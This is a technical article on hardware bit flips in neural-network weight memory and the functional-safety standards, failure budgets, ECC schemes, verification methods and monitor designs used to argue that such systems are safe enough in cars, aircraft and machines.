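ISO 26262 is the main functional-safety standard for road-vehicle electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could occur, and how well the people involved could avoid harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Less serious hazards get no ASIL and require only normal quality management.

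The standard then uses three measures for random hardware faults. The single-point fault metric is the share of the fault rate that is either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of dangerous faults not covered) / (rate of all faults)

Only safety-related hardware counts. The latent fault metric covers faults that do no harm on their own but stay hidden until a second fault occurs. A broken ECC circuit, for example, has no effect until a bit flips. The start-up test that deliberately flips a bit would expose this fault. The third measure is the rate of dangerous failures that remain after all protection, which Steiner and colleagues express in FIT.

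| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Remaining failure rate (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no target | no target | below 1,000 |
| B | above 90% | above 60% | below 100 |
| C | above 97% | above 80% | below 100 |
| D | above 99% | above 90% | below 10 |

At 10 FIT, a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would have one such failure every 100 days.

#### One weight memory

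These targets apply to everything that contributes to a hazard, so Steiner and colleagues allocate only 4 per cent of the permitted failure rate to DRAM, which is 4 FIT at ASIL B or C and 0.4 FIT at ASIL D.

The camera's 100 megabytes of weights had a failure rate of about 50 FIT (failures per billion hours). If a car used the same memory with no protection, and every fault were counted as dangerous, the memory would have a single-point fault metric of zero and a failure rate over 12 times the DRAM budget for ASIL B.

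The DRAM would fail ASIL B even if a developer assumed that most bit flips hardly change the model. Steiner and colleagues assume that 70 per cent of DRAM faults affect a single bit, which is 35 of the 50 FIT. If the weights are in FP32 and only the top exponent bit matters, one in 32 of these faults is dangerous, or about 1 FIT. The other 15 FIT come from faults that affect several bits or return data from the wrong address, and those are much more likely to be harmful. Counting all of them as dangerous brings the total to 16 FIT and gives a metric of 68 per cent, which is too low for ASIL B. The developer would also have to recheck the 1 FIT figure after every retraining.

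ECC can miss faults that corrupt several bits of a word. In *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety*, Buch (2023) calculates how often a code detects a completely scrambled word. With 8 check bits, one in 256 possible words is valid, so a scrambled word has a 1/256 probability of passing as correct. SECDED also accepts any word that is one bit flip away from a valid one, because it assumes a single error and "corrects" it. Each valid 72-bit word has 72 words one flip away, so the probability of missing the error is 73/256, or 28.5 per cent.

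The same 8 check bits therefore detect 99.6 per cent of scrambled words if the controller only reports errors, but 71.5 per cent if it also corrects single flips. For most data, giving up correction would mean stopping the program whenever a bit flipped. But a device can reload weights from a golden copy, so detection is enough if the reload is fast or a backup can take over.

The table applies Buch's figures to the 50 FIT. It assumes that 1 FIT comes from wrong addresses, the lowest share Steiner and colleagues considered. ECC misses these faults because the memory returns a valid word from the wrong place.

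| Protection | Remaining dangerous faults (FIT) | Single-point fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| None, all faults counted as dangerous | 50 | 0% |
| SECDED with correction | 5.0 | 90% |
| Same check bits, detection and reload only | 1.1 | 98% |

SECDED with correction just misses the 4 FIT budget. Detecting errors and reloading the weights meets that budget but not the 0.4 FIT budget for ASIL D, mainly because of address faults. A checksum for each block of weights would catch most address faults, since a block read from the wrong place would not match its checksum. The check has to finish within the time the car can tolerate the fault, which may be a fraction of a second if the model controls the brakes. The weights also share the DRAM budget with everything else in memory, so their actual allowance would be smaller.

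#### A complete car memory

Steiner and colleagues applied the same measures to a complete memory system with LPDDR4, the low-power DRAM in Tesla's self-driving computer and NVIDIA's Drive Xavier. They modelled two layers of protection: ECC inside the memory chips, followed by SECDED in the memory controller. The ECC inside the chips corrects single-bit errors but doesn't report double-bit errors, and in 17 per cent of double-bit errors it adds a third wrong bit.

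Memory makers don't publish how often each type of error occurs, so the team tried three plausible mixes. The control unit's total remaining failure rate was between 262 and 529 FIT, of which 96 came from parts other than the DRAM. The limit for ASIL B is 100 FIT, so the unit missed it even with the most favorable mix. In a later paper, Steiner and colleagues extended the analysis to the newer LPDDR5 memory and to the effect of safety measures on speed.

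Buch, an engineer at the memory maker Micron, reached the same conclusion for LPDDR memory with ordinary ECC. He estimates that multi-bit and addressing errors account for 30 per cent of a newer chip's fault rate, and cites a field study of servers in which multi-bit faults made up half of all faults. He calls the result by Steiner and colleagues independent confirmation, but they took their error types and the 4 per cent budget partly from a presentation by another Micron employee. The two analyses use different methods but share some important assumptions.

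Buch proposes either running an error-detecting code after the normal ECC or adding more check bits. A code with 16 check bits for every 256 data bits can correct single flips and still detect 99.58 per cent of scrambled words. It uses half as much extra memory per data bit as the usual 8 check bits for every 64.

Designers can also divide a requirement between independent parts, which ISO 26262 calls decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements on separate channels, or the safety processor can carry the full ASIL D requirement while the AI chip has none. The second arrangement works only if the safety processor can prevent the hazard without relying on the AI chip to be correct. It can block braking for an object whose apparent speed is 4,000 kilometres an hour, but it can't detect a pedestrian that the AI chip missed unless it has its own source of information,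 such as radar.

### Standards for AI and for industrial machines

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full international standard, but must review it within three years. ISO/PAS 8800 covers problems with a vehicle's AI components, including models that work as trained but aren't good enough, design mistakes and random hardware errors. A weight changed by a memory fault is a random hardware error, so the hardware targets of ISO 26262 still apply.

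IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, is the general functional-safety standard behind many industry-specific ones, including ISO 26262. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Engineers measure failure differently depending on how often a safety function has to act. Micron describes three modes: low demand, such as an emergency shutdown that operates at most about once a year; high demand; and continuous operation. For high-demand and continuous operation, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures, which at SIL 3 must be below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 100 FIT.

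For low demand, the standard limits the probability that the function fails when it is needed. If dangerous faults occur at a rate λ and engineers test the function every T hours, that probability averages about λT/2. Suppose a model that detects gas leaks on video has the same 50 FIT of unprotected weight memory. With a test every ten years, the average probability is 0.0022, which is in the SIL 2 range. A yearly test cuts it to 0.00022, which is in the SIL 3 range, and a monthly test to 0.00002. Faults in the sensor, the processor and the shutdown valve also count toward the limit, and the model's own mistakes add to the risk.

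ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that supervise AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The lockstep processor that checks an AI chip is an example of the second. According to the certification company Nemko, TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements.

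Its planned successor, TS 22440, would add requirements in its first part, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as a project for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The second part gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The third gives examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until the specification is final, a manufacturer can use the drafts for ideas but can't claim to comply with them.

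### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in certain products and systems for listed uses such as critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults inside the system or in its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require redundancy or set a failure rate.

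Developers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life. A corrupted weight can make the stated accuracy wrong and the performance inconsistent. If a flipped bit reduces a detector's accuracy from the stated 95 per cent to 60, the instructions are wrong for that device, though still correct for the model the developer tested.

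Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and misleading inputs among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. It doesn't mention bit flips, but a Rowhammer attack or a forged weight file clearly falls under the general duty to resist tampering. Signed updates and protected reference hashes would be natural evidence of compliance.

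*Recital 75*, an introductory passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of a fail-safe plan that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens. Stopping suits a factory robot, but a pacemaker or a drone needs a backup that keeps working.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

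Even then, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act lists vehicle and aviation laws separately in Section B of Annex I. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies only a few of the Act's articles to high-risk AI in products covered by those laws, and Article 15 is not among them. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those products. Car makers therefore have to follow vehicle approval law, and ISO 26262 remains the more detailed guide to memory faults.

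The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, expects manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Medical devices stay under the Act itself, so a pacemaker with a high-risk AI function would have to meet Article 15 from August 2028.

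Some edge devices will fall outside the high-risk category. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the definition of a safety component to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model that stops a press when a worker's hand comes near would qualify, but one that only adjusts the press to save energy would not. Article 15 would not apply to the energy-saving model, so its developer would have to decide how much protection its weights need.

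## Can a model be shown to meet a failure-rate target?

An assessor decides, for a regulator or a customer, whether a system is safe enough to use. Nobody can confirm a target of fewer than one dangerous failure per billion flight hours just by observing flights. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, and a fleet of 6,000 airliners would need 170 years to fly that many. The developer has to build an argument from smaller measurements instead.

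For bit flips in stored weights, the argument would run like this:

1. Engineers know how often particles flip bits in the memory that holds the weights.
2. They know what share of those flips is critical, which here means that the flip causes a dangerous output.
3. They know what share of the critical flips the protection catches before any harm occurs.
4. The layers of protection fail independently, so engineers can multiply the shares that each layer misses.
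5. Therefore, the hourly rate of dangerous outputs is below the target.

The calculation behind the conclusion is a single product:

dangerous rate = upsets per gigabyte-hour × gigabytes of weights × critical share × undetected share

### The failure budget

Suppose an aircraft carries a model with 0.1 gigabytes of weights, and one flip in 1,000 is critical. The University of Surrey estimated 60 upsets per gigabyte-hour for the storm of 11 November 2025. At that rate, the model would have 60 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.006 critical flips per hour, or about one a week. Dividing the target of 10⁻⁹ by 0.006 gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the protection may miss at most 1.7 critical flips in ten million.

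That calculation treats the peak of a storm as if it lasted all year. The storm raised radiation to almost ten times the normal level, which implies about 6 upsets per gigabyte-hour in ordinary conditions. Dyer puts the 1956 storm at 2,520 upsets per gigabyte-hour, about 1,000 times the background rate, which implies about 2.5 in ordinary conditions.

| Basis for the upset rate | Upsets per gigabyte-hour | Critical flips per hour | Share that may escape detection |
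|---|---|---|---|
| Storm peak, November 2025 | 60 | 0.006 | 1.7 in 10 million |
| Saab flights, scaled up | 10 | 0.001 | 1 in a million |
| One tenth of the November peak | 6 | 0.0006 | 1.7 in a million |
| One thousandth of the 1956 storm | 2.5 | 0.00025 | 4 in a million |

The failure-rate target matters more than the choice of row. If a wrong output would be a major rather than catastrophic failure, the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour. At 6 upsets per gigabyte-hour, the protection can then miss up to 1.7 per cent of critical flips and still meet the limit. The draft aviation standard for machine learning covers nothing more severe than major failures, so it will be much easier to show that the first models it covers meet their target.

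The critical share of 0.001 is an assumption. In FP32, the top exponent bit is one of 32 bits, or about 3 per cent. If every flip of that bit were critical, the critical share would be at least 0.031, and the budget would be about 31 times tighter.

### Where the premises can fail

#### The wrong faults

The product counts only flips in stored weights. In Google's proton tests, most silent errors seemed to come from arithmetic circuits and on-chip memory, at a rate equivalent to about nine a year per chip in orbit, or 0.001 per hour. Such errors need a separate term with its own critical share, which engineers can't take from tests that flip one stored bit at a time. The beam tests by Coelho and colleagues corrupted whole rectangles of a layer's output. Their fault injector predicted failure rates to within a factor of 1.7 on average. A developer could cover an error of that size with a safety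 margin, but the error for a particular model may be larger.

#### Inputs that the tests left out

Coelho and colleagues also found that a fault's path through the model depends on the input, especially in models that use attention. A flip can therefore look harmless in tests and still do harm in service, and the critical share has to include such flips. Suppose a flipped weight spoils the model's output for one image in 10,000. A test with 1,000 images would miss it about nine times in ten. But a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 images an hour, so the flip would spoil the output for about 11 of them before an hourly check repaired it.

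#### Flips that accumulate

At 6 upsets per gigabyte-hour, the example model would accumulate about six flips on a ten-hour flight if nothing repaired them. Their separate effects can probably be added, since Chai and colleagues found that eight flips together did about as much damage in the language models they tested as eight separate flips would. In a storm like that of 1956, the same model would accumulate about 250 flips an hour, and tests of single flips don't reliably predict the effect of that many. Frequent repairs keep the number of flips low enough for the simple product to hold.

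#### Common causes

Layers of protection that share a power supply or a reference file can fail together, as three voting circuits can. Even if only a small fraction of their failures has a common cause, multiplying the fractions of errors that each layer misses greatly underestimates how many errors get past all of them.

Solar storms are a common cause too, because they raise the upset rate in every computer on the aircraft at once. *The Importance Of Single Event Effects For Atmospheric Radiation Scales*, a poster by Dyer, Ryden and colleagues, reports that the 1956 storm lasted about 1.6 hours over Britain, and Dyer expects one of that size every 40 to 70 years. A storm that short would add less than half a per cent to the long-run number of upsets, even at 1,000 times the normal rate. But the chance that two redundant channels are down at the same time, like the chance of two flips in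 one memory word, rises with the square of the upset rate, so it would be a million times higher during the storm. Over 40 to 70 years, those 1.6 hours would cause roughly three to five times as many double failures as all the ordinary hours combined.

An argument based on average rates could leave this out entirely. According to the poster, the IEC and EASA methods for avionics cover quiet conditions and set no standard for solar storms. Airlines could avoid much of the exposure by flying lower, since the neutron flux near the poles in a 1956-sized storm is about 15 times lower at 20,000 feet than at 40,000. But they would need reliable warnings, and a researcher quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026) says current alerts give at least ten false alarms for every true one.

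### How much testing can establish

If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to 5 per cent when np is 2.996. After n trials without a failure, p is therefore below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

To show that protection misses fewer than 1.7 critical flips in ten million, a team would have to inject about 18 million critical flips and catch every one. If the team chose bits at random and only one in 1,000 was critical, it would need about 18 billion injections. Coelho and colleagues made six million injections in their large study.

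Splitting the protection into two layers greatly reduces the number of trials needed, but only if the layers miss flips independently. If each layer misses fewer than one flip in 2,450, two independent layers together meet the limit, and about 7,350 successful trials per layer are enough to show this. (The confidence in both results together is slightly lower.) Neither set of trials tests independence, however. Testing it directly means running both layers together, which again takes 18 million trials. In practice, engineers look for parts the layers share and remove them, which is sensible but doesn't measure how independent the layers are.

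The trials must also be independent. Memon and colleagues counted the 39 wrong "bird" answers from their irradiated board as one event, because one corrupted state caused them all. Counting them separately would have multiplied the rate by 39 and made the estimate look much more precise than it was.

Beam tests often end with only a few events, and the table shows how little a small count reveals about the true average.

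| Events observed | 95% range for the expected number | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 3.0 | – |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

Memon and colleagues saw two silent corruptions with the wide beam and none with the narrow one. The upper limit on the cross section for the narrow beam is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², slightly above the estimate of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² for the wide beam, so the results don't show that the narrow beam was any less harmful.

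If neutrons at 40,000 feet corrupt that board's answers as easily as the protons did, the board would have between 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ silent corruptions per hour at the IEC reference flux. Although this range is 30-fold, all of it is below the limit for major failures and above the limit for hazardous ones, so more beam time would not change either conclusion. Other errors might, because the range covers only counting uncertainty, and the reconstructed exposure for one run could be wrong by up to 62 per cent.

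### Why a rate cannot describe an attacker

In the example, 0.1 gigabytes of weights contain 800 million bits, of which 800,000 are critical. One in 1,000 flips caused by particles hits a critical bit, but an attacker who knows the model can aim for one every time. For attacks, the assessor can use the critical share to count the targets, but not to estimate how often an attack will succeed.

Past experience doesn't provide the missing attack rate. Ten years without an attack are not ten independent trials, because attackers respond to the value of the target, new tools and the defences themselves. Someone with a working attack may be able to use it on every device of the same type within a day. Two identical channels protect well against random upsets, but the same attack may defeat both.

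In a security argument, the developer replaces the failure rate with a conditional claim that an attacker with specified abilities and knowledge can't succeed. For a drone, the claim might be that someone who controls the update server but lacks the signing key can't make the drone run altered weights. The developer supports this claim with the design of the signature check and secure boot, a rule against installing old versions, and independent testers' attempts to bypass these protections. The developer needs separate claims for other routes to the weights, such as a second program on the same chip or physical access to the board.

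Probabilities are still useful where an attacker can only guess. An attacker who tried a trillion altered files a second for ten years would have a chance of about 3 in 10⁵⁷ of matching a given SHA-256 hash by luck. That chance hardly matters, because the attacker is far more likely to steal the key or find a flaw in the program that checks the hash, and no formula gives the probability of either.

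Security claims can also become outdated. Before GPUThor, a developer might have argued that ECC stops Rowhammer attacks on a workstation GPU. That argument no longer holds, even though the GPU hasn't changed. An assessor should therefore ask who will review the claims when new attacks appear.

### Proving limits on what a flip can do

Engineers can try to prove that no bit flip does harm, instead of testing a sample of flips. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program for this called BFAVerifier. It covers every possible flip in any one weight or bias, and every input in a chosen region.

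For example, a 4-bit weight of 3 is stored as 0011, and one flip can turn it into 2, 1, 7 or −5. BFAVerifier therefore replaces the weight with the whole range from −5 to 7. Suppose the weight multiplies an input between 0 and 2, and the rest of the network gives the correct class a lead of at least 12. The lead can't fall below 12 − 5 × 2 = 2, so no single flip in this weight changes the answer. BFAVerifier calculates such limits layer by layer. If they are too loose to prove that the answer can't change, it splits the range into smaller parts. If that also fails, it passes an exact version of the problem to a general-purpose solver, which either proves that no harmful flip exists or finds one.

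Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 8-bit networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They began with 55 pairs, each made up of a network and a safety property they could prove it satisfied when no bits were flipped. They used retrained networks because they could prove few of the properties for the original ones. For each pair, they then allowed up to one, two or four flipped bits in a single parameter, which made 165 cases.

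| Result for ACAS Xu | Cases |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against all the flips considered | 14 |
| Harmful flip found | 133 |
| Undecided after an hour | 18 |

In four cases out of five, changing one parameter was enough to break a property that the intact network satisfied. But the program proved that, on average, between 98.0 and 99.9 per cent of the parameters were safe, depending on the property. These networks have about 13,300 parameters, so perhaps 13 to 270 of them need extra protection for a given property. A designer could easily store three copies of each. This is probably the most useful result for an assessor, because it gives a proven upper limit on the share of critical parameters for the inputs covered, rather than an estimate from sampling.

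The method did better on networks that recognise handwritten digits. For one with three hidden layers and 110,000 parameters, it proved 316 of 360 cases safe, found a harmful flip in 10 and left 34 undecided. Each case covered only one image, or that image with slight changes to its pixels.

The proofs assume that only one parameter changes, but Yao and colleagues flipped up to 24 bits in their attack experiments. Checking even pairs of parameters is impractical, because a 13,300-parameter network with 8-bit weights has about 106,000 possible single flips but 5.7 billion ways to flip one bit in each of two parameters. The proofs also don't cover errors in the arithmetic.

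Network size is another obstacle. The digit network took about 2,000 seconds per case on a data-centre GPU when the pixels could vary. If the time grows with the square of the parameter count, a model with 100 million parameters would take over 50 years for a single image. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend the method for floating-point networks, because an attacker can almost always find a flip that breaks the network.

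The average squared error can provide a weaker limit. Bacellar and colleagues show that if each bit of an 8-bit weight flips with a small probability p, the expected squared error in a neuron's sum is about 21,845 × p times the sum of its squared inputs. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the error exceeds a margin M is at most that expected value divided by M². For 100 inputs of 1 and a margin of 100 steps, the limit is 218p. The actual chance is about 100p, because only the 100 sign bits can cause so large an error. After an hour without repairs at 6 upsets per gigabyte-hour, the limit is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for this one neuron, so the bits would still need error correction to meet a target of 10⁻⁹. The formula assumes independent flips, and Bacellar and colleagues warn that correlated faults can make widespread damage more likely. Their floating-point version leaves out infinities and NaNs,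 which are the worst results.

Tyagi and colleagues compared an accelerator with a numerical safety target, and Steiner and colleagues did the same for a car's memory, but neither calculation covers every step from a particle to a dangerous output.

### Designing the system so that nobody has to trust the model

A designer can avoid most of these calculations by treating every output of the model as possibly wrong and relying on a separate monitor to block unsafe commands and a simple backup to take over. The assessor can then assume that every upset in the model causes a dangerous command, and doesn't need to estimate the critical share.

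Suppose the monitor needs one kilobyte of data and tests itself every second. At 6 upsets per gigabyte-hour, it has 6 × 10⁻⁶ upsets per hour. Each disables it for at most a second, so it is disabled for at most 1.7 billionths of the time. The model, with 0.1 gigabytes of weights, has 0.6 upsets per hour. If all of them led to dangerous commands, one would get past a disabled monitor about 10⁻⁹ times per hour, which is right at the target with no other protection. At the November storm's peak, both upset rates would be ten times higher, so the result would be 100 times higher. The designer would therefore add error correction or keep three copies of the monitor's data, which adds very little overhead for a kilobyte.

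The same design also handles the model's ordinary mistakes, which probably happen far more often than once in a billion hours. It also helps against an attacker who overwrites all the weights, as long as the attacker can't change the monitor or the backup.

This approach works only where someone can define a safe command without knowing the right answer. A limit on how far the elevators may move is easy to state, although it must still leave the pilots enough control in an emergency. To catch a missed pedestrian, the monitor needs its own source of data, such as radar, and the assessor must then determine how often the model and the monitor miss the same person.
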